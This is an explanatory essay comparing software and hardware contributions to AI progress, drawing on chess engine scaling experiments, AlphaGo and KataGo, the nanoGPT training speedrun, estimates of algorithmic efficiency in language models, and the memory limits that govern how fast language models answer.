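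The year is less certain than this suggests. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used measurements of how many positions Stockfish searches per second on old processors, and moved the date to 1997. But one of these measurements, from a 75 megahertz Pentium of 1995, suggests an earlier date. It searched 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that the calculation assumes, enough for a rating of almost 2,980. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years this far back can be wrong by a factor of a few, so "a desktop computer of the mid-1990s" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

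Actual programs for home computers reached Kasparov's level only around 2006. Hippke puts the gap at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power (6.6 to 10 doublings).

### What a doubling is worth

The follow-up also lists how much strength Stockfish 8 lost each time its computing power halved. Averaged over groups of four halvings, the results are:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
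|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

A software improvement worth 100 points therefore equals four doublings of hardware (about 17-fold) at the top of this table, one doubling (about 2-fold) in the middle, and less than half a doubling (about 1.4-fold) at the bottom. A hardware-equivalent figure for a chess program means little without the level of play at which it was measured.

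Part of the reason is that the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that a computer has to be six times faster to look one move further ahead. In experiments from the 1970s, each additional move added about 200 rating points to programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, or about 77 points per doubling of speed. Above 2,000, the gain per move began to shrink.

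### Old programs on new computers

Hippke also tested the opposite case in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In short games, Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 (2021) to play equally well. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, so software contributed five doublings and hardware three.

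A comparison over about 25 years gave a more lopsided result. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, was rated 2,415 on a Pentium from 1994. Hippke gave it roughly 200 times as much computing power and ran it against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it about 941 points behind. Stockfish was rated 3,630, so Rebel's new rating would be 2,689. The 200-fold increase in computing power therefore added only 274 points, or about 36 per doubling. This is a rough figure because Rebel's old rating and Stockfish's come from different lists.

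To bring Stockfish 13 down to Rebel's level on modern hardware, Hippke had to give it 800 times less computing power than Rebel.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, and conventional search never worked well for it. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was the first to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. It combined search with neural networks that suggest promising moves and estimate which player will win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, measured its strength on different amounts of hardware:

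| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

Going from 8 to 176 GPUs, or 4.5 doublings, added 250 points, about 56 per doubling. At smaller scales, going from 1 to 2 GPUs added 557 points, while going from 4 to 8 added only 40.

A year later, a better program made a much larger difference. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, whereas the original AlphaGo had also learned from human games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs (Google's own AI chips), while the older version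 ran on 48.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol. At 56 points per doubling of hardware, the gap of 1,446 points equals about 26 doublings. AlphaGo Zero also used a twelfth as many chips, which adds another 3.6. The total of over 29 doublings would be equivalent to having about 700 million times as much hardware.

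That number is not credible. It comes from extrapolating one program's results over 4.5 doublings to a range several times as wide, although each doubling of hardware usually adds less strength than the last. Going from 176 to 280 GPUs already added only about 42 points per doubling. The large rating gap may also be inflated, as it was for Stockfish, because these programs are closely related.

The 100–0 match allows a more careful estimate. A player who wins 100 games out of 100 very probably has an expected score of at least 97%, which means a lead of at least 600 points. At 56 points per doubling of hardware, this lead plus the 12-fold difference in chips equals about 14 doublings, or a factor of 20,000. Even this estimate assumes that the old program would have kept improving at the same rate on far more hardware than anyone tested. The match alone shows only that the better program was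 worth more than a 12-fold increase in chips.

Much of the improvement came from the design of the network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained different designs on the same set of games. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, added over 600 points. Using a single network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Zero's network was strong even without search. Playing the move that the network rated highest gave a rating of 3,055, only 89 points below the original AlphaGo searching with 176 GPUs. But the network had learned from 29 million games of self-play in which the program searched before every move, so some of the computation that the original AlphaGo needed during a game had been moved into training rather than eliminated.

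### KataGo: the same strength for a fiftieth of the training

The first programs of this kind took a great deal of computing to train. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor), trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. It won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years.

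Both programs trained on the same type of GPU, so none of this 50-fold saving came from newer chips. The saving equals 5.6 doublings, or almost 10 years of hardware progress at the current rate reported by Epoch AI.

One of Wu's changes was to vary how long the program searches before each move in its training games. Many quick games are best for teaching the network who will win from a position, because each game provides only one result. But teaching it which moves are good requires long searches. AlphaZero used 800 simulated continuations for every move. KataGo initially used 600 on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, and learned only from the turns with a long search.

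KataGo also predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, comparing the prediction with the final board shows where the mistake was, which the result alone would not. Training also took less computation because it started with a small network and moved to larger ones.

Wu says much of the gain came from general methods, but some came from features designed for Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* credits KataGo's changes with "several orders of magnitude" of improvement over earlier work such as ELF OpenGo, which is hard to reconcile with Wu's factor of 50. The gains may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that chess and Go may need different balances between playing more games and searching more positions.

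### Grace's comparison of six fields

Grace studied how quickly algorithms had improved in six fields, including chess, Go, physics simulation and factoring large numbers. She concluded that the gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, and that they mostly came in small steps.

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Grace attributes roughly half of this to hardware. In Go, each doubling of computing power added around 100 points, with diminishing returns, which is also consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

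These estimates are uncertain, partly because hardware and software often changed at the same time. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, explains that the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play each other on standard hardware. The association's top rating jumped around the end of 2008, when it had just moved to faster computers with four times as many cores and added a new program, Deep Rybka 3. Other lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a jump, so Grace concluded that the new hardware and the new program had both contributed.

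Her sample probably favours fast progress, because some of the physics and optimisation results came from reports written to highlight large improvements. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her overall estimate but gives it "low confidence". "Hardware" in such comparisons can also include higher spending. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which covers chess, Go and three other fields, found that designers increased their computing power faster than the underlying hardware improved.

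### Why the two gains cannot simply be divided

Programmers write for the computers they have, so a program from 2020 may be much better than one from 1994 on a fast computer but only slightly better on a slow one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, therefore separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To isolate the third, he proposes measuring how many times less computing power the new program needs to match the old one on old hardware, and how many times more the old program needs to match the new one on new hardware. If the second factor is much larger than the first, adaptation matters a lot.

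Stockfish 3 needed 32 times more computing power to match Stockfish 13. Stockfish 13 dropped to Stockfish 3's level when given about 30 times less, although Hippke based this second figure on only ten games. The two figures are almost the same, so adaptation apparently mattered little over those eight years.

After 25 years of software improvements, Stockfish 13 could match Rebel with 1/800 of the computing power. Rebel was 941 rating points weaker. If each doubling of computing power added 36 points, Rebel would need 26 doublings, or about 70 million times as much computing power, to catch up. It would probably need even more, because returns diminish.

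The same problem appears when one tries to divide the rating gain into percentages. Hippke's figures allow a rough comparison:

| | Pentium (1994) | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,870 | 3,630 |

The estimate of 2,870 is for Stockfish 8 searching 90,000 positions per move, the figure Hippke uses for the Pentium. The 3,630 figure is for Stockfish 13. The total gain is 1,215 points. If the hardware changes first, it adds 274 points and the software adds 941, or 77% of the total, the share Hippke reports. If the software changes first, it adds only about 455 points, or 37%. Neither order is more correct, though Stockfish 13 would probably do better than Stockfish 8 on the old computer, which would narrow the gap between the two shares.

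Neural networks make it even harder to separate software gains from hardware gains. A commenter under Christiano's post argued that the search methods were old, and that Go programs improved mainly because new hardware made neural networks practical. KataGo, running on a single CPU core with almost no search, reached a rank on an online Go server that, according to the commenter, older programs could not reach even on large clusters. But training such a network requires a lot of hardware.

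Developing conventional programs also takes computing power. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1994. Hippke's experiment shows that a desktop computer of that time could have run a champion-level program, but it doesn't show that anyone could have written one then.

Still, the objection hardly affects the comparison between KataGo and ELF OpenGo, which trained on the same type of GPU. The Stockfish versions also differ by a factor of about 30 in whichever direction one measures. In both games, better software was worth a factor of 30 to 50 on unchanged hardware. The chess experiment also shows that ordinary computers can have enough power for a task about ten years before anyone has a program that uses it well. The argument from hardware overhang is based on this gap. Hippke suspects that future algorithms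 will use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better, but that is a guess from a single game. Hippke calls for similar tests on tasks such as image and speech recognition.

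## Training language models with less compute

For language models, the closest equivalent to the chess experiments is the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The starting program took 45 minutes in May 2024. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds, 35 times faster on the same type of chip.

The speedrun measures progress on one small model under controlled conditions. Other researchers' estimates for the whole field range from about 2 to 20 times less training compute each year for the same performance.

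### The nanoGPT speedrun

A program has to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to guessing among about 27 equally likely tokens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached this loss by reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. That version has 124 million weights.

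The rules in Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, let contestants change almost anything except the text the model learns from. Contestants must also repeat the run often enough to show that its average loss meets the target. Since the chips, data and quality stay the same, the whole gain comes from software. The official time excludes compilation, which took around five minutes on a first run in early 2025.

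Jordan's list of records shows what the main early changes were worth. The last two columns sort them by type and effect:

| Date | Change | Minutes | Type | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, new way of encoding word order | 45 to 31.4 | Architecture and tuning | Fewer operations |
| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | Optimiser | Fewer operations |
| October 2024 | New activation function, normalisation and starting weights | 22.3 to 15.2 | Architecture | Fewer operations |
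| October 2024 | Muon's extra work shared among the GPUs | 15.2 to 13.1 | Optimiser code | Faster running |
| October 2024 | Newer version of the PyTorch library | 13.1 to 12.0 | Kernels | Faster running |
| November 2024 | Extra connections that skip layers, and other tweaks | 10.8 to 8.2 | Architecture | Fewer operations |
| November 2024 | 16-bit numbers for intermediate results | 8.2 to 7.8 | Precision | Faster running |
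| November 2024 | FlexAttention with much longer stretches of text | 7.2 to 5.0 | Kernels and data handling | Both |
| January 2025 | 8-bit numbers in the output layer, and other tweaks | 3.4 to 3.1 | Precision and tuning | Both |

Muon is an optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Standard optimisers treat each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The update for this matrix can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where S describes how strongly the update acts in each direction. Muon leaves out S, so all directions count about equally. Computing U × Vᵀ exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently. Jordan reports that the model learns about 1.5 times as much from the same data, with less than 2% extra running time.

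Later contestants found less obvious ways to save time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes how the time fell from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. One change gives each GPU the beginnings of at least 16 different documents per step. Another prepares the next batch of data on the CPU while the GPUs are busy. A third halves the work of multiplying a matrix by its transpose, since the result is symmetric and the program has to compute only half of it.

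### Fewer operations or faster running?

Most of the gain came from doing less arithmetic. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, but the number of training tokens had also fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, so the time per token had hardly changed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the number of operations in each record run, and found that faster execution contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest.

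This net figure understates the value of engineering. The three changes in the table that mainly made the program run faster together gave a 1.33-fold speed-up. Some of that speed-up only offset slowdowns elsewhere, such as the extra work that Muon had introduced. The starting program was also well tuned, so there was less to gain.

A change that lets a model train in fewer steps can also make each step slower. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record attempt from May 2026 that added a small correction to the attention layers, where each token draws on earlier ones. The correction improved learning enough to cut the run from 1,480 steps to 1,450, but each step took 55.1 milliseconds instead of 54.3, so the total time on eight H200 GPUs fell by only 0.7%. Running 1,450 steps without the correction saved three times as much time, but the model missed the target loss.

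### How fast is that per year?

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where the ideas came from (METR 2026). Techniques taken directly from published research or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Measured in doublings of speed, over half of the gain came from applying methods that others had developed, so the starting program was a somewhat weak baseline, though much less weak than those in many early GPU comparisons.

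This also makes the yearly rate hard to interpret. Training was 31 times faster in March 2026 than in May 2024, a gain of over 6-fold a year. But the starting program resembled a model from 2019, and Gundlach, counting from that year, gets only about 1.6-fold a year. His figure seems the better guide to long-run progress, because much of the contest was spent catching up on progress made before it began.

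Progress has slowed. Training became 15 times faster in the first eight months but only 2.3 times faster in the next 17. In July 2026, METR estimated that each further 1% cut in training time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the time again would cost about $170,000, although a single run costs about 50 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. AI agents now also work on these improvements, which could lower the cost.

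### Do the gains hold in larger models?

Many of these improvements also work on larger models, at least up to moderate sizes. Jordan used the October 2024 program to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, the size of the largest GPT-2. Matching that GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program. This reduced the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the speed-up for the small model at the time was about 3.5. Gundlach also found similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small model.

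Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale, particularly those that add extra structure to the network. But Muon has been used to train much larger models, and METR names Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as examples.

The contest can also miss methods that help only in large runs. Djdumpling tried several optimisers that need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the entire speedrun. A large language model trains for hundreds of thousands of steps, so they might be useful there.

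Karpathy has used many of the speedrun's improvements in his own training program. In January 2026, he reported training a model that surpassed the original large GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison 2026). The cost fell 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, but part of this came from better hardware.

Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about 10 times as much computation in 2024 as in 2019. He uses a peak rate for the H100 that requires 8-bit numbers or matrices with many zeros. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the hardware gain would be about 5-fold. Dividing Karpathy's figure by these hardware gains leaves a 60- to 110-fold gain from software and data, or a factor of 1.8 to 2 each year.

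The choice also affects the estimated gain from faster running. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024 to better use of the hardware, but using the 16-bit rate would raise this to 4 to 5. Faster running therefore probably mattered more before the speedrun than during it.

### Measuring progress across the field

In 2020, OpenAI published an influential estimate of algorithmic efficiency in image recognition. Training AlexNet in 2012 took 3.1 teraflop/s-days, where one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day. By 2019, EfficientNet reached the same accuracy with 0.069 teraflop/s-days. This is a 44-fold reduction in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

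Researchers cannot measure language models in the same way, because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top scores on benchmarks. Researchers mostly use one of two approaches instead. The simpler one is to choose a benchmark score, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it fell.

With so few models, this can give absurd results. In a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

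The other approach fits a statistical model to many systems at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × log10(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from ten times as much compute, and b rises as software improves. Suppose b rises by Δ in a year. To reach the same capability as before, log10(F) can then be smaller by Δ/k, so the necessary compute falls by a factor of

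10^(Δ/k)

The main estimates differ widely:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025), median of the trends | 16 | – |
| Scher (2025), overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
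| Ho (2026), overall judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges in the table are not strictly comparable, because some are 95% intervals and others 80%. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6, but two alternative methods in the paper gave 10 and 20.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how quickly later models match a level of capability that earlier ones had reached. This rate is relevant to how soon smaller developers can reproduce a capability, but it is a poor measure of how fast the best models improve, because copying a known capability can be much easier than creating a new one.

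*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists estimates of around 3 to 4 times a year from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress*. The first two concern training, but the third comes from the prices of running models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the best software also use the most compute, the statistical models attribute some of the software's benefit to compute and underestimate software progress. If the best software is concentrated in small language models, they overestimate it. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill showed that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers had found.

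Ho still thinks training efficiency is likely improving several-fold a year, because different methods and some direct comparisons support that estimate. For example, the newer model gpt-oss-20b scored much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But better algorithms alone can't easily explain his best guess of 10 times a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are not that different.

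### Gains that grow with scale

One possible explanation is that some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The formula above rules this out if only b changes, because the saving of 10^(Δ/k) does not depend on F. If a better algorithm makes k larger instead, the saving grows with the size of the run. Suppose the old and new algorithms perform equally well at a compute level F0, and k rises from k0 to k1. An old training run with compute F can then be replaced by one that needs less compute by a factor of

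(F/F0)^(1 − k0/k1)

If k rises by 25%, the exponent is 0.2, which gives a 10-fold saving for a run 100,000 times larger than F0 and a 100-fold saving for one 10 billion times larger.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared small Transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

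Removing several improvements that researchers had made to the Transformer since 2017 made the model less efficient but hardly affected how its performance improved with compute. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9.

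Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The second row refers to a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. An influential 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion.

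The total gain equals about 2.1-fold a year, and 88% of it, measured in doublings, comes from the first two rows. For very small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain since 2012, even including estimates for better data, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold. A developer with little compute may therefore have gained far less from better algorithms than the usual yearly figures suggest.

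The extrapolation is a serious weakness. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on a trend continuing over about five more orders of magnitude. The total is also sensitive to details of the analysis, and the paper's conference abstract gives 6,930 instead of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since there is little research on scaling them, which is the same weak-baseline problem that affected the GPU comparisons.

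There is also some evidence against scale-dependence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested statistical models in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and found that this change seemed negligible. This does not settle the question, because the compute used for notable models grew about 4-fold a year, which makes it hard to tell whether better algorithms or larger runs caused the gain.

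*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and calls the evidence for scale-dependence conclusive. That seems too strong for experiments on such small models, but the implication it draws is important. If better algorithms need more compute to be useful, inventing many of them without adding chips would improve AI less than forecasts usually assume. Researchers might also overlook good ideas that look unimpressive in small tests.

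Another problem with scale-dependence is that the rate of progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year, but with no new algorithms. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

### Better data

Better training data is the other main explanation. Ho thinks it may account for most of the measured progress, citing an argument by Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter the text heavily, add examples written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on data for the tasks they care about.

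Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself show how to train a better model than the original with the same compute. Estimates that count distilled models can therefore exaggerate progress at the frontier. Some studies that tried to exclude these models still found very fast progress, so distillation cannot fully explain it.

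Gundlach's comparison with GPT-2 suggests a smaller role for data quality. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original probably processed about 100 billion. But OpenAI apparently went through the same text about ten times, and much of the saving may have come from avoiding this repetition. Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. Even this may overstate the gain in general performance, because the newer dataset may happen to suit HellaSwag.

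The speedrun cannot settle the dispute because its rules keep the data fixed. Its gains show that other improvements matter, but not how much developers gained by choosing better text. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets either. They cite research in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, but add that newer datasets could matter more.

The importance of data probably depends on what one measures. A model trained on many worked mathematics problems can do much better on a mathematics test without becoming much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing for specialised benchmarks, which could help explain why some estimates based on benchmark scores are so high. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains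 this more easily than scale-dependence does.

### What a yearly factor says about running speed

A yearly factor for algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a given level of performance. A developer can use the saving to finish sooner, rent fewer chips or train a better model. Training time may not fall by the same factor, because GPUs might run the new algorithm less efficiently. Conversely, FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so it doesn't count as algorithmic efficiency.

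The factor is an even poorer guide to how fast the finished model runs. The speedrun's main track has always allowed about 124 million active weights per token, so training became 35 times faster while the work needed to produce a token stayed roughly the same. Some improvements reduce the compute needed both to train a model and to run it. The Chinchilla rule led developers to train smaller models on more text, and smaller models need less compute to produce each token. In image recognition, OpenAI found that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times less compute per image five years later, about the same rate of improvement as in training.

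Other improvements can reduce the training compute a model needs but make each answer slower and more expensive. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Ho and a colleague estimated that on some benchmarks this improved performance as much as using about 10 times the training compute.

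## Making language models answer faster

A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers makes its user wait more than three minutes at 50 tokens a second. Reading the prompt (prefill) is usually quick because all the prompt's tokens already exist, so the GPU can process them in parallel. The model has to write the answer (decoding) one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

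### Why memory limits the speed

To produce a token for a single user, a GPU fetches every active weight from its main memory and uses it for just one multiplication and one addition. Fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights that take up one byte each, and runs on an Nvidia H100, which can read about 3.3 terabytes a second. Reading all 70 gigabytes takes 21 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic would take only 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate.

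Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on one GPU as

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the arithmetic rate and b the batch size, here the number of users the GPU serves at once. The first term is the time for reading weights and the second the time for arithmetic. The GPU can do both simultaneously, so only the longer one counts.

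Reading the weights takes the same time however many users share them, so a larger batch doesn't slow responses until the computation takes as long as reading the weights. This happens at b = p × C / (2 × B), or about 300 users on an H100. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12 with one user and 4 cents with 300. The real saving is smaller, because each user's text also takes up memory and chips don't reach their specified peak rates.

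Splitting the weights across eight GPUs gives eight times the bandwidth, which would allow about 380 tokens a second. But the GPUs also have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer. In a simple version of Erdil's model, this adds 4 × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) per layer for n GPUs. With 80 layers, as in Meta's Llama 2 70B, the limits are:

| GPUs | Tokens a second without communication delays | With delays |
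|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 |
| 8 | 377 | 262 |
| 16 | 754 | 308 |
| 64 | 3,017 | 208 |

Beyond about 16 GPUs the answer comes more slowly, much as the cortex simulation ran slower on eight IPUs than on four.

In his full model, Erdil also includes the time it takes to start each exchange, and assumes that GPUs reach only 75% of their specified bandwidth. The model gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second for the similar Llama 3 70B on H100s, and 105 on V100s, which are two generations older. Doubling the memory bandwidth alone shortens the time per token by at most about 20%. Newer GPUs have therefore reduced cost much more than latency.

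### Reading less from memory

Engineers have found many ways to serve the same chips' users better, but some of them do little for any one user's waiting time:

| Technique | Latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Unchanged at first, worse with very large batches | Much higher |
| FlashAttention | Better, mainly for long prompts | Higher |
| Paged memory for the cache | Little change | Higher, because more users fit |
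| Lower precision | Somewhat better | Higher |
| Sparse experts | Much better with few users | Higher |
| Speculative decoding | Much better | Higher with small batches, little gain with large ones |

FlashAttention speeds up the part of the model that compares tokens with each other. A 10,000-token prompt requires up to 100 million comparisons in each of many parallel units. A simple program writes all the results to the GPU's main memory and then reads them back. FlashAttention does the comparisons in small blocks that fit into the fast memory on the chip, so it does the same calculation while moving much less data to and from main memory. This mainly shortens the wait for the first token.

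During decoding, the program stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache the GPUs read per user. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, whose cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of text, the GPUs must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so in batches of more than about seven users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's cache needs only about 60 kilobytes per token because it stores a compressed version, which requires more arithmetic.

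Early serving programs often reserved one continuous stretch of memory large enough for the longest answer a user might get. Paged memory, which the open-source program vLLM introduced in 2023, assigns memory in small blocks as the text grows, much as an operating system does for the programs it runs. This wastes less memory, so the GPU can serve more users at once.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision reduces the memory they take up and the time needed to read them. Erdil estimates that going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights raises Llama 3 70B's speed from 83 to 122 tokens a second and cuts the cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens. Each answer is only 1.5 times faster, even though there is a quarter as much data to read, because the communication delays remain. Rounding the weights can also make the answers worse.

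Sparse experts also leave less to read. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so serving one user requires about 18 times less reading. With many users this advantage disappears, because different tokens need different experts. If the model uses one in s experts and chooses them at random, a batch of b tokens needs a share of

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of them. DeepSeek R1 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so s is 32 and a batch of 32 tokens should need 64% of them. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, report 50% to 60%, presumably because some experts are more popular than others. At a batch size of 128, the formula gives 98%. Throughput still benefits, because each token needs less arithmetic.

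Large services also spread the experts over more GPUs. In a layer with 256 experts, going from 8 GPUs to 64 reduces the number each GPU holds from 32 to 4. This leaves more memory for caches and lets each expert process more tokens each time the GPU reads its weights. Many services use separate GPUs for prefill and decoding, so a long new prompt does not interrupt answers in progress.

### Speculative decoding

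When a GPU serves few users, its arithmetic units are mostly idle, so they can check several guessed tokens at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens. The large model then calculates its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. This takes barely longer than producing one token, because the GPU still reads the large model's weights only once.

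The program accepts drafted tokens in order until it rejects one, which it replaces. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model. Every pass therefore produces at least one token. If the program accepts each token with probability a, it gets a second token with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The expected number per pass is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

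With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this gives 3.4 tokens per pass. If the small model takes 5% as long per token as the large one, drafting four tokens adds 20% to the time per pass, which reduces the speed-up to 2.8 times. Longer drafts have diminishing returns, since even an infinitely long one would yield only five tokens per pass at this acceptance rate.

The quality of the output does not change, because the program corrects for the differences between the two models. Let p be the large model's probability for a drafted token and q the small model's. If p is at least q, the program accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

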